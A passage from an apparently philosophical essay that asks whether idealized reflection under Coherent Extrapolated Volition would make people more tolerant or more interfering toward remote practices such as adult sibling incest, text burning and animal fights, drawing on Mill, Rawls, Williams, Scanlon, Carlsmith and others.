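This reply is good but incomplete, because having power over people doesn't make their outlook an option for us. Williams describes our relation to future generations as a purely notional confrontation in which we do have some power. We can influence them, though we can't live as they will. He concludes that we shouldn't try to seal our values into their society. If new developments gave us more influence over their outlooks, he thinks we would do better not to use it, except to pass on free inquiry and reflection. Outsiders with a superintelligence might be in a similar position toward a community whose way of life they could never share. If so, the AI's power would be a reason for restraint and would not make the outsiders' judgments any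 more appropriate. The comparison is least convincing when a practice has victims, because they may want something different from what the people who run it want.

### Slavery and the "gasp of horrified realization"

The campaign against the British slave trade is the best-known case in which an objection to a remote practice grew with information and argument. In the 1780s few people in Britain had seen the inside of a slave ship. After campaigners formed a committee in London in 1787, Thomas Clarkson travelled from port to port collecting evidence from sailors, and bought shackles and thumbscrews to show audiences. The campaigners published a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* with its captives packed in rows. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his autobiography in 1789. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against the trade in 1792, and Parliament banned it in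 1807.

The story fits the premises well. Evidence corrected ignorance, and abolitionists used the slogan "Am I not a man and a brother?" to urge people to apply a principle that most of them already professed. The moral circle also widened. Singer notes that some Europeans still regarded Africans as outside the bounds of ethics less than two hundred years before he wrote. Most of those who signed the petitions were acting on nosy preferences.

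The British also acted on their objection to the slave trade. After 1807 the Royal Navy began to seize other countries' slave ships. In 1851 British forces bombarded Lagos, citing the trade as justification, and Britain annexed the city ten years later. People can use an entirely correct objection as a pretext for interference that has worse motives.

The example has weaknesses as evidence about idealized reflection. Enslaved people's revolts and economic interests also helped to end the trade, and historians disagree about how much each mattered. Some defenders of slavery read the Bible carefully and reasoned at length from it. Other objections also faded over the following centuries. Yudkowsky imagines the America of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would be disgusted by interracial marriage, and might even wonder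 whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. If he is right, people came to object more to a practice with victims and less to one that had merely disgusted them. That would fit the view that reflection dissolves purity-based objections and sharpens victim-based ones, though two examples are too few to establish a pattern.

Yudkowsky expects more discoveries like the one about slavery. He wants the extrapolation to go far enough to reach "our gasp of horrified realization" at some common practice that seems as normal and harmless now as slavery once did. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school, and living without access to sandestins, the magical servants in Jack Vance's fantasy novels. The last is a joke, but it reflects the fact that nobody can say in advance what the practice will be. Under CEV, "if we predictably scream later, the rules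 change now," so such objections would be acted on before anyone held them.

His expectation rests on the belief that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years. Most modern readers will agree, but they are judging by modern standards, and any society will tend to see history as progress towards its own views. Past moral change may help predict what later people would condemn, but it is harder to use as proof that they would be right.

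### *Three Worlds Collide*

Yudkowsky (2009) wrote a story about this kind of horror, *Three Worlds Collide*. He explains in the introduction that he wrote it to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. The opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, is set in a future in which AI never worked but people travel between stars through wormholes. A human science ship meets two alien species.

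The Baby-Eaters are peaceful and scientific, and they eat most of their own young, who are conscious and suffer. Eating the young is central to their morality, not a custom they regret, and a parent who hid a child would be their model of a wicked person. The human crew can't tolerate the practice, although the novelist Peter Watts observes in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew have surprising trouble explaining exactly why it is wrong.

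The Super Happy People are kinder than humans and far more powerful. They have ended suffering among themselves, and they can't tolerate a species that lets its children feel pain. They propose to alter all three species. Humans would stop feeling pain, and the Baby-Eaters would eat only young that can't yet feel anything. In return, the Super Happy People would take on some of the other species' values. Yudkowsky wrote a "Normal Ending", in which the plan goes ahead, and a "True Ending", in which the crew blow up a star to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity, killing billions of people.

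The story puts its readers in the position of the remote community. Readers can probably think of reasons why pain belongs in a human life, such as that it teaches courage, and they can see that the Super Happy People find those reasons about as persuasive as humans find the Baby-Eaters' reasons. The story also coherently depicts minds that are well informed and kind, and that are intolerant because they are kind. So anyone who thinks that nicer people must be more tolerant needs to argue for that.

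A story can't show how likely any of this is. Yudkowsky decided what the Super Happy People would want, and they aren't humans who have reflected. Humans who reflected might become just as kind and still care about letting others run their own lives. Readers also disagree about who is right. The fan wiki All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* reports that one of the most common reactions is to prefer the "Normal Ending". Those readers sided with powerful aliens who wanted to change humanity for its own good.

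### How a believer could become stricter

People can also become stricter without counting any new victims, if they reason better from a doctrine they keep. Suppose the believer who hates the yearly burning of the text holds that every copy is holy and that nobody may destroy what is holy, even if they own it. She is angry about the fire, which is public and festive, but never thinks about the printer in her own town who pulps misprinted copies. Given more time, she would notice him. She might realize that she had objected to mockery all along. She would then have nothing against the printer and less against a community that means no insult. But if she kept her premises, she would object to the printer too, and would stop making allowances for foreigners who don't know any better.

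The third premise therefore applies to any principle, whoever holds it. A man who thinks sex between close relatives is wrong in itself may not have applied this view to people he will never meet. If he applied it consistently, he might start objecting to couples he now ignores.

In reply, Singer accepts that a rule such as "Do not commit adultery", held regardless of consequences, can be disinterested and free of contradiction. But he thinks that anyone who proposes such a rule to others is either expressing a preference, which should count for no more than any other preference of equal strength, or claiming that the rule is true independently of what anyone wants. He finds the latter claim mysterious and, because he thinks evolution can now explain ethics, unnecessary. Hare's fanatic would not be persuaded, and a religious believer can say that the rule comes from God. Evolution may explain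 why people have moral beliefs, but that isn't enough to show that no god exists.

Believers can therefore hope that extrapolation will prove them right. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda members programming a superintelligence who are unusually afraid of getting it wrong. He thinks they would want everyone's volition extrapolated far enough for the whole world to see the light of Islam. An atheist might favour the same procedure because he expects it to produce atheists, and they can agree on it only because neither side knows the result.

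### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The argument is strongest for the animal fights. Singer mentions that the Romans made captured barbarians kill each other to entertain crowds. Animal fights are much the same entertainment, differing mainly in the species of the victims. Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal weight, above all the interest in avoiding pain, though he doesn't claim that a mouse's life is worth as much as a human's. An objector needn't accept his whole theory. If she already thinks that her neighbour shouldn't set his dogs on each other, she can object to the arena on the same principle, and knowing more about what the animals go through will probably strengthen her objection.

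She would have trouble limiting her objection to the fights, because farms in her own country may hurt far more animals. Such reflection could make her object more to her own society than to the remote one. Some people would find that conclusion so unwelcome that they would decide animals matter less than they had thought. Even if she and others like her were right, they might be a minority of the people whose wishes CEV extrapolates.

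The argument is weak for the sibling couple. A wider moral circle adds no victim, because the couple has no children and both consent. If an outsider starts to care about more people, the siblings are the obvious people to include. In 2014 a majority of the German Ethics Council recommended decriminalizing consensual sex between adult siblings. The Council's *Press Release 08/2014* (2014) notes that people in such relationships feel that the threat of punishment forces them to hide or deny their love.

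Singer (2014), in *Should Adult Sibling Incest Be a Crime?*, discussed a man from Leipzig who had spent several years in prison because he refused to leave his sister. Singer asked whether the law should follow a feeling of repugnance that may have evolved because our ancestors lacked effective contraception. He did more than any other philosopher to develop the case for wider concern, and he evidently didn't think it counted against such couples. Someone could agree with him about prison and still think the relationship wrong, but they would need a doctrine to support that judgment, since there is no victim.

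Reflection would affect the objection to burning the text differently depending on who is reflecting. An impartial reasoner of Singer's kind would see no victim in the burning. But if she counted nosy preferences, as Hare was inclined to do, the number of believers could lead her to support banning something she doesn't think is wrong. The believer could come to object more strongly, for the same reasons that would turn her against the printer. An atheist with the same facts and extra time to think would not have the believer's premises to reason from.

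## The view that people would still object but refuse to interfere

A believer who thinks hard about people burning the holy text may become angrier and still decide not to interfere with them. Some people expect this to be common. They think reflection would change how people act on their objections more than it would change the objections themselves.

Most arguments for this view come from writers on religious wars, laws against private vice, or how citizens should treat one another. They gave reasons for restraint but rarely predicted what anyone would want after idealized reflection. To derive a prediction from their work, we have to ask which of their reasons would still persuade someone who knew far more than anyone knows now and could have an AI interfere with almost no effort.

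### Objection, acceptance and rejection

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, the German philosopher Rainer Forst divides toleration into three components. The objection component is necessary because someone who doesn't object is indifferent or approving and has nothing to tolerate. The acceptance component is the set of reasons for putting up with the practice, which outweigh the objection without cancelling it. The rejection component is the set of stronger reasons that mark where toleration stops. A woman might think the sibling couple's relationship degrading but tolerate it because she accepts that they may run their own lives, then stop tolerating it if she learned that one of them was a child.

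Forst adds that toleration has to be voluntary. Someone who can't stop a practice merely endures it, unless she would leave it alone even if she could stop it. Hardly any outsiders have power over the three remote communities, so their present restraint is little evidence of how tolerant they are. An AI working out what they would want done would have to determine whether they would interfere if they could, which most of them have never had to decide.

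A person who has moral reasons both to object and to accept seems to believe that it is right to permit a wrong. Forst answers that these reasons are of different orders. Her objection may depend on a view of the good life that other people can reasonably reject, while her reasons for acceptance concern what people may force on one another. This paradox is also milder than it seems, because the two judgments are about different acts. A man can think that his sister is wrong to leave her husband and that he would be wrong to lock her in the house to stop her.

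Forst also discusses the tolerant racist, who hates a group but holds back from harming its members. If restraint alone made someone tolerant, the racist would become more tolerant as his hatred grew, as long as he still did nothing. Forst concludes that he should give up his racist beliefs rather than be praised for not acting on them. Good reflection would therefore have to remove objections that come from hatred, as the first view expects, before toleration could apply to some of the objections that remained.

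### Mill on offence and on polygamy

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, retorts that they disregard his by persisting in their abominable worship. Mill replies that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and another person's offence at his holding it, just as there is none between an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it. If Mill is right, a million outsiders who each mildly want the siblings apart do not simply outweigh two people who want to stay together, because the outsiders want something that isn't theirs. It is a separate question whether a procedure for adding up preferences should therefore leave out the outsiders' preferences.

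The comparison with the purse works only if everyone already knows who owns what. That is easy to grant for the siblings, whose lives are presumably their own. But the believer may think that every copy of the text belongs to God, and that the people who burn it are therefore the thieves.

Mill's best answer to her is an argument from reciprocity. He imagines a country with a Muslim majority that bans eating pork. The majority is sincerely disgusted by the practice and believes God abhors it, and the ban persecutes no religion, since none requires eating pork. Mill thinks the only good ground for condemning the ban is that the public has no business interfering with people's personal tastes. A Christian who relies on that principle to protect his freedom to eat pork must also respect it when other people's habits disgust him. Otherwise he is left with what Mill calls the logic of persecutors,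 which says that we may persecute others because we are right, and that they may not persecute us because they are wrong.

A believer might reply that she *is* right, and that idealized reflection has given her better grounds for saying so. This reply threatens another of Mill's arguments more than it threatens the argument from reciprocity, which doesn't depend on people's ignorance. Mill says that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. That is a good reason for restraint among people who know little about one another's lives, but a weaker one for people who have learned everything relevant.

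Mill discussed a case close to that of a remote community, the Mormons, who had left the places where their neighbours persecuted them and settled in the desert of Utah. Some of them practised polygamy, and Mill said nobody disapproved of it more deeply than he did. He thought it chained half the community and so violated the principle of liberty. But when another writer proposed a "civilizade" to end it, Mill answered that he knew of no community with "a right to force another to be civilised". He thought critics could send missionaries to Utah and argue against the doctrine at home, as long as they didn't silence its teachers.

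Mill supported this restraint only if the Mormons did not attack other nations, anyone dissatisfied with their ways was completely free to leave, and those who suffered under the bad law were not asking outsiders for help. He admitted that the customs of the world taught women that marriage was the one thing they needed, so many might prefer being one of several wives to not being a wife at all. He still considered their choice as voluntary as women's choices in other kinds of marriage, though those choices were not very free in 1859.

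CEV would complicate Mill's condition about asking for help. Mill could observe only whether the women asked, but an AI that extrapolated their volitions might find that most of them would ask if they had grown up with other choices. Outsiders could then interfere in the women's name while the actual women told them to go away. Someone who shares Mill's attitude has to decide whether the actual request or the hypothetical one matters. Mill's text doesn't settle this, because nobody in 1859 could have found out what the women would ask for if they had grown up differently.

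### Reasonable disagreement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls explained why conscientious people who reason well can still disagree about how to live. He called the causes the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complex and conflicting, and people who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Many moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and a person's life experience affects how she assesses evidence and values. Someone who recognizes these burdens can think her opponents mistaken without thinking them stupid or wicked. Rawls argued that reasonable people who recognize the burdens won't use political power to repress other reasonable views.

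The burdens justify that conclusion only when combined with the premise that people shouldn't coerce one another on grounds that those they coerce could reasonably reject. Forst finds an early version of this premise in the seventeenth-century French Protestant philosopher Pierre Bayle. Bayle argued that a reasonable believer knows her faith ultimately depends on personal trust, so she can't use its truths to override the respect that people owe each other.

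Idealized reflection would lighten some of what Rawls calls the burdens of judgment. People who knew more would face less conflicting evidence, and people with more time could make vague concepts sharper. But they would still have lived different lives, and might still weigh loyalty against freedom differently. Any disagreement that survived would be harder to blame on ignorance or haste. A modest person might take that as a reason to leave others alone, while a less modest one might conclude that the others had started with bad values and that waiting for them to learn better was pointless. Rawls's argument works only on people who are already willing to justify themselves to those they coerce. Experiments would be needed to show whether awareness of their own fallibility makes people more tolerant in practice.

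### What tolerance costs, and what it gains

In *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, the American philosopher Scanlon concludes that he has a lot to lose from religious toleration, although it first seemed easy to him because he isn't religious. He would be very unhappy if almost everyone in his society gradually became deeply religious and religion became central to all public discussion, even if the law still fully protected his right to stay out of it. Tolerance gives his opponents as much right as he has to shape what their common society becomes, by setting an example as well as by voting.

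In return, the tolerant person gets a better relation with his fellow citizens. Any society will contain people who disagree about what it should be like. If each group treats the others as less than full members, they will be in conflict at the deepest level. Scanlon adds that intolerance can also spoil relations within a family. A parent who makes other people's standing depend on their agreeing with him must apply the same condition to his own children, who may grow up to disagree.

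Scanlon recognizes that this argument depends on shared membership of a political society. A church can exclude people who reject its beliefs without being intolerant, because membership would be pointless if the church had to include everyone. An outsider who objects to the sibling couple isn't their fellow citizen and may never meet anyone who is. An isolated community has little influence on what her own society becomes, so she loses almost nothing by tolerating the couple, but she gains almost nothing either. The political theorist Edyvane doubts that the relation is secure even between fellow citizens. He argues in *Toleration and Civility* that liberal toleration depends on a fraternal solidarity among citizens that is unlikely to flourish under liberal freedom.

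The argument might regain some force if an AI acted on everyone's wishes at once. The outsider and the siblings would then live under the same power and both contribute to its decisions, which is much of what makes people fellow citizens. She would have reason to want a relationship with them in which neither side's standing depended on the other's approval. But the argument would persuade her only if she cared about that relationship, and people who have never dealt with each other may not.

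Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essays on AI and differences in values suggest a reason not to interfere that doesn't depend on shared citizenship. In one of them, *Being Nicer than Clippy*, he points to two parts of human ethics: niceness, which involves giving some weight to what other agents want, and respect for the boundaries between agents. These let people with very different values live alongside one another without first agreeing about what is good.

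Niceness alone wouldn't protect the three communities. A nice person would care about what the siblings want, but also about what millions of distressed outsiders want. Respect for boundaries would protect them better, because the siblings could then decide about their own relationship however many people mind. But this helps only where people roughly agree on where the boundaries are, just as Mill's purse example depends on agreement about who owns the purse. Few outsiders would claim that the siblings' bodies fall within their own boundaries, but the believer might well claim that the text falls within hers, or at least outside those of the people who burn it.

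### Toleration, truce and indifference

Bernard Williams doubted that much of what people call toleration is really an attitude of toleration. In the first chapter of *Toleration* (1996), a collection edited by the philosopher David Heyd, he says that toleration seems necessary when groups with conflicting convictions have to live together, but also impossible because people need it only for things they find intolerable.

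Williams describes several other attitudes that produce the same behaviour. After the European wars of religion, some people became sceptical about every church's claims, while others decided that God didn't much mind how people worshipped. Both groups stopped persecuting, but they had also stopped thinking that the differences mattered much. Elsewhere, rival groups left each other alone because that was the best either could get. Williams calls this a Hobbesian equilibrium, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and thinks it is unstable because each side has a motive to strike first if it fears the balance will shift.

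His doubt is a serious problem for anyone who expects people to keep objecting but refuse to interfere. If their restraint on reflection is indifference, their objections have dissolved. If it is a truce, it ends when one side becomes strong enough to break it. A small, isolated community has little to bargain with now, and would have nothing if a superintelligence helped its critics.

People might refuse to interfere because they respect one another's autonomy, meaning each person's right to form her own convictions and live by them. In *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?*, Williams finds two difficulties with this popular answer. First, autonomy is a disputed ideal, so it gives no reason for restraint to someone who doesn't value it. Second, a person who took autonomy very seriously would have to avoid social pressure as well as force, and if she may express her disgust only in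 calm argument, it becomes hard to believe that she is very disgusted.

Williams prefers a political version, which rules out only the use of state power. The tolerant person may still think a way of life sinful, warn her children against it, and do everything she decently can to talk people out of it. He adds that anyone who claims authority over others must have a justification to give each person they constrain. Rulers who have none treat those people as enemies, much as the Spartans treated the helots, whom they had subjugated.

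This version suits the believer, who can hate the burning and freely condemn it, and still refuse to have an AI stop it. If she wanted it stopped, she would owe the people who burn the text a justification, and they deny that the book is holy, which is the reason she would give. But Williams leaves open how good a justification has to be, and he allows that medieval kingdoms may have had adequate ones by the standards of their time, so a believer who wanted the burning stopped could hope that hers was adequate too.

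Toleration might not last among people who had reflected thoroughly. Heyd wonders whether it will prove to have been an "interim value", belonging to the period between an age that suppressed every deviation and an age that regards nothing as a deviation. On that account, a person who kept improving would eventually either drop an objection or act on it. Scanlon considers a similar idea and rejects it, because he thinks some disagreements aren't defects and better people would still have them. He would like his own society to attach less importance to sexual attractiveness, for instance, and sees nothing illegitimate in wanting that, though other people want the opposite. If he is right, even people who had reflected very well would keep some objections that they had no reason to drop, though they would have no right to enforce them.

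### Whether toleration can be imposed

Someone who wants everyone to leave the siblings alone also has a nosy preference, because her wish is about how the siblings' critics behave. If an AI enforced it, her values would overrule those of the people who wanted to interfere.

In Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, a questioner named Christian Rovner was uncomfortable that CEV might let a majority coerce a minority, and decided that he must be a pure libertarian. He protested that he wasn't imposing his libertarianism on anyone, since libertarianism is about *not* imposing one's will on others. Yudkowsky told him to take one more step and say, "I won't impose my libertarianism on humankind," meaning that he wouldn't choose libertarianism on humanity's behalf.

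Yudkowsky left open whether libertarianism is correct, and conceded that if it is, he was wrong to design a starting process that allows coercion. He had once held a version of libertarianism that ruled out even the smallest touch without consent. But he argued that a collective process can decide to give individuals complete control over their own lives, while a process built on individual control can't turn itself into a collective one, so he thought it safer to start with the collective process. He guessed that humanity would then adopt a bill of rights, but he refused to write one into the AI because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

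Scanlon gives the usual reply to the charge that enforcing tolerance is intolerant. He says that persecuted people's rights need protection, and that a demand for tolerance can't be a demand to do whatever one believes one must. A tolerant rule gives every group as much standing as it can claim while granting the same to the rest. Under such a rule, the siblings' critics still control their own lives but not the siblings', so they lose much less than the siblings would if the critics won.

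The reply is convincing about the rule, but Yudkowsky's point was about who gets to choose it. Scanlon's own account gives Yudkowsky some support, since Scanlon thinks many different systems of rights are acceptable and none is ideal. A programmer who wrote one of them permanently into a superintelligence would settle questions that Scanlon wants people to keep open. But the siblings need the protection before humanity has finished deciding. People who merely decline to interfere may not help them much, either. To counter others who want the couple separated, they would have to actively want nobody to interfere.

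### Practices with victims

Every reason for restraint is weaker when a practice hurts someone who hasn't agreed to it. Mill's "no parity" argument compares a person's feeling about his own life with a stranger's offence, but an animal injured in a fight has more at stake than either person. Mill held that society may act when conduct damages the interests of others, and in his *Principles of Political Economy* he thought the reasons for protecting children by law applied just as strongly to animals. His reasons for leaving the Mormons alone don't apply to the fights, because animals can't leave, and their failure to ask outsiders for help isn't evidence that they are content when they are unable to ask. Respect for boundaries also counts against the organizers if the animals have boundaries of their own.

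Yudkowsky gives an extreme example of unlimited non-interference. He imagines that most of humanity turns out to be selfish and adopts a rule that anyone with computing power may do what he likes with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The rule harms none of the people voting on it, so only the minority who care about fairness oppose it. Letting people live as they choose also assumes that they are able to choose, which is a problem in the case of infants. An AI that followed only an infant's own extrapolated wishes might never turn the infant into what adults would recognize as a grown human being.

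Objectors can also disagree about who the victims are. Augustine, the Christian bishop, at first defended toleration for reasons that included love for people in error and freedom of conscience. Later, during a split in the church, he concluded that the same reasons could make force a duty if nothing else would save a person's soul. Someone who thinks the people burning the text will be damned for it may reason the same way and see them as victims of their own rite. Mill would answer that the idea of a duty to make other people religious lies behind every religious persecution. The objector might accept that and still think eternal damnation matters more.

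For outsiders who don't share such a doctrine, these arguments settle the case of the sibling couple, because both siblings consent and a person who finds the relationship degrading has good reasons to leave them alone. The burning is almost as clear, because the people who burn the copies made them and hurt nobody, though a believer who thinks that God owns the text or that souls are at risk might not be persuaded. The arguments don't settle the case of the animal fights. An objector who is unsure how much animals matter may hold back because reasonable people disagree about it. One who is sure they matter can still worry that interference will fail or cause more suffering than it prevents, but a superintelligence could remove most of that worry.

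## The view that the answer depends on starting values and method

Each of the other three views predicts one main effect of reflection. A fourth group of writers thinks that nobody can make such a prediction without saying who is reflecting and how. They claim that different people would reach different conclusions, however well each reflected. They also claim that a single person would reach different conclusions under different procedures, even if each procedure had a fair claim to be called ideal. If only the first claim is true, an AI could work out what the believer would want done about the burnt text, and would find that an atheist would want something else. But if the believer's own conclusion depends on the procedure, there may be no fact about what she would want.

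### Ideally coherent eccentrics

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs or conflicting aims, and he enjoys vividly picturing his victims' pain. Brandt's test of vivid exposure to the facts would probably make him crueler. Hare's argument wouldn't stop him either, as long as he was willing to give up the word "ought". If reflection consists only of better information and better logic, it leaves this Caligula as cruel as before. He would watch the animal fights fully aware of every wound and not object to them.

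Sharon Street, another American philosopher, discussed Caligula in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, along with other "ideally coherent eccentrics" such as a man who lives to count blades of grass. Street is a constructivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that normative truths, if there are any, depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. In Street's version, a person has reason to do whatever follows from her own judgments about reasons once they are coherent, so Caligula has reason to be cruel. Street replies in part that we tend to hear this unwelcome result as a claim about morality, when it concerns only what he has reason to do overall.

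Moral realists, who think that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, say that Caligula has missed something. Street compares this to insisting, without evidence, that one has won the New York lottery, because so many coherent outlooks are possible that our own is unlikely to be the one that matches an independent truth. Realists can reply that a lottery has known odds, but nobody has shown that every coherent outlook is equally likely to be right. This dispute is about who is right, though, and realists could win it and still agree that Caligula would remain cruel after idealized reflection.

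Coherence rules out more than one might expect. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. In one version, his preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting the agonizing operation he scheduled. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which argues for a different reading of the case, discusses Street's point that the man's earlier and later selves would be in conflict. Some eccentrics may therefore turn out to be incoherent once we describe their lives in more detail. Those who remain show only that coherent people *could* differ this much, not how much the people who now object to the sibling couple would differ.

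### Whether real people would differ

In *The Life-Goals Framework*, Lukas Gloor, who rejects moral realism, explains why he expects real people to differ. He defines a life goal as something a person wants for its own sake and pursues strategically, which means she looks for better ways to achieve it, tries not to lose it, and doesn't confine it to one part of her life. A doctor who works hard to save patients at her hospital but never considers how to save lives outside it has only what Gloor calls a life plan.

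Gloor thinks people arrive at both much as they decide how to spend a weekend. When he chooses between skiing and staying at home, he pictures the slopes and the queues, then the warmth at home and the worry about missing out, and reframes the options until one feels like his. He usually knows the relevant facts already. The decision is hard because his motives conflict and there are no official criteria for ranking them. If people also decide what their lives are for in this way, their temperaments and histories will lead them to different answers without anyone making a mistake.

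Some of these goals concern how strangers live. A woman whose goal is to reduce suffering wherever it occurs has a reason to end the animal fights. The believer's goal might be to live up to an ideal, which Gloor calls a trajectory-based goal. His example is Achilles, who tried to be the bravest warrior without calculating which battles would bring him the most fame. Similarly, a believer who wants to be a faithful guardian of the text may never ask how many burnings she could prevent, but she would feel she had failed if a burning no longer bothered her.

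This account relies on introspection, and Gloor accepts that some life goals are ill-inspired. He describes a person with agoraphobia who has made it her goal to spend happy moments near her house, and he admits that it is hard to say exactly what makes a goal unhealthily limiting. If many purity-based objections resemble her goal, reflection might remove much of the variety he expects.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines whether most people with power would converge on the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. It takes the case for convergence seriously:

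- People with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy.
- Many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.
- Prevailing views on slavery, democracy and women have improved over the last few centuries.
- Superintelligent advisers could correct errors and let each person simulate millions of years of reflection from many starting points.

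Moorhouse and MacAskill don't find this convincing. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them reveals little about what people ultimately want. People also conform because holding unusual views brings penalties. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Such agreement might not last if reflection removed the pressure that produced it.

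They add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whatever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will have put them far apart.

Modern people judge moral progress in history by values that might not have won if another country had industrialized first. Some of that progress also depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do that, and neither can animals made to fight.

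The essay's main argument covers both realism and anti-realism. If realism is true, the correct morality may strike most people as alien. They might come to believe it without being moved by it or, if moral beliefs always motivate, they might avoid learning it. If realism is false, nothing outside people makes their views converge, and ethics contains many "free parameters", which are questions that facts and logic leave open. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. The idealizing procedure has free parameters too, since people have to decide how to weigh intuitions against simple theories, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far from their present views they are willing to go.

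This argument applies only partly to objections. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, where a small disagreement could waste most of the value. Deciding whether to condemn the animal fights requires much less precision. Two people could disagree by a factor of ten about how much an animal's pain matters and both still think it matters more than an afternoon's entertainment. The burning is different because the believer and the atheist disagree about whether the text is holy at all, rather than how holy it is.

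Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt the popular middle position that, on reflection, humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think shared human preferences are too weak to produce such precise agreement. They find it more likely that almost nobody would converge, or that something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments, would lead very different minds to the same view.

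One criticism of the essay is that it assumes people would find the correct moral view, if there is one, by reflecting. People might instead perceive moral truths through something like a moral sense. If so, asking an AI without that sense to help with reflection could be a serious mistake. The man who regards his revulsion at the siblings as moral perception would agree, because he thinks years of argument might make him more consistent but less perceptive.

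### How one person could reach several verdicts

*On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), an essay by Joe Carlsmith, is mainly about the possibility that one person's reflection could lead to several different conclusions. Carlsmith examines what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of her would value it. On this view, the idealized self's attitudes make something valuable, so there is no independent answer for checking whether we have idealized her properly. By contrast, we can check whether someone is a good judge of the time by looking at a clock.

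One option is to give everyone full information. Carlsmith points out that this would require something like a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines a version of himself with such a brain, whose favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, and who cannot explain the appeal. The ordinary Carlsmith cannot tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone wrong. Information can also change people in ways they now dread. An altruist might learn that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn him into an egoist. After reading it he would call the change an insight, but he now considers it brainwashing.

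Another option is to use whatever reflection procedure the person now prefers. But she may have no settled preference, and if she does, she would have no way to discover that the procedure was a bad one. Using the procedure her idealized self would choose doesn't help either, because almost any process can produce a person who approves of it, just as someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

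Carlsmith allows that many procedures might lead to the same conclusions. If they don't, he thinks idealized selves are better understood as advisers. A person can choose which of them to trust, and in choosing she partly creates her values instead of discovering them. A woman who asked what she would think of the siblings after ideal reflection might therefore get several answers and still have to make up her own mind.

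Two earlier critics had raised related problems for theories like Railton's, in which a fully informed self advises the actual one. In 1994 David Sobel argued that no single adviser could know what every possible life is like. For an Amish woman who has never heard of other ways of life, that ignorance is part of what her life is like, and an adviser who has lived many other lives can't experience it. If the adviser lives the lives in sequence, each will affect how she experiences the next. If she forgets each one before starting another, defenders of the theory have to explain how she compares them once all the memories return. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that acquiring so much experience would change the adviser's character. The actual person might then have no reason to treat this stranger's advice as authoritative.

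Sobel's worry about order applies to the sibling couple too. Suppose an outsider, Miriam, feels uneasy about them and wants to know what she would think after reflection. She plans to study the arguments about consent and to spend several years in a community that prizes family roles, where a sister is someone who will raise your children if you die and who can tell you the truth because she wants nothing from you. Miriam will have the same facts and patience whichever she does first.

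If she begins with the arguments, she considers the principle that adults may do together whatever they both freely choose. She tests it on boxing, dangerous sports and unhappy marriages, and comes to trust it. When she then joins the community, she admires its families and sees its ban on love between siblings as a sensible protection for children who grow up in the same house. The couple are adults and nobody pressured them, so she concludes that they are doing nothing wrong.

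If she begins with the community, she becomes a sister in the full sense and comes to feel that the role is valuable partly because it excludes romance. When she turns to the arguments, she agrees that consent is necessary but denies that it is sufficient, because she now knows of something good that two people can destroy by agreement. She concludes that the siblings have degraded their relationship, though they have harmed nobody else.

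Miriam keeps whichever verdict she reached, even after she learns how she would have reached the other one. The Miriam who started with the arguments thinks the community trained the other's feelings, while the Miriam who started with the community thinks the other learned a theory of relationships before having the relationship that refutes it. A panel of Miriams could discuss the disagreement, but somebody would first have to decide how many to include from each order and whether a majority would be enough.

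The example shows that such a result is possible, though for many people the order might make no difference. The two Miriams could also agree not to interfere, since the one who objects may think the siblings have spoilt only what was theirs. But she might have learned from the community that relatives have a duty to step in, and concluded that outsiders do too.

### Extrapolating further

Differences like these can grow as extrapolation goes further. *CEV*, a short online essay, argues that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes." It compares a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian. Their ideologies hardly predict how polite or kind they are from day to day. Ideology is a better predictor of how they vote or give to charity, and it best predicts what they would do with complete power over the universe. At that point, one person's paradise would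 be hell for the others. The essay expects the condition that people be "more the people we wished we were" to draw mainly on such grand ideals.

A man who would be civil to the siblings if they lived next door might therefore leave no place for them in a universe he designed. One reply to the essay is that extrapolation should use concrete situations, so that the man would react to an actual couple. This would help if his ideal is a fantasy he has never compared with real people, but not if he has made the comparison and kept the ideal.

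The essay suggests finding humanity's coherent wishes first and then extrapolating them. That might produce more agreement, but it would also give present attitudes more influence over the result. If most people now find the sibling couple disgusting, the AI might start from shared wishes that already count against the couple.

### Replies

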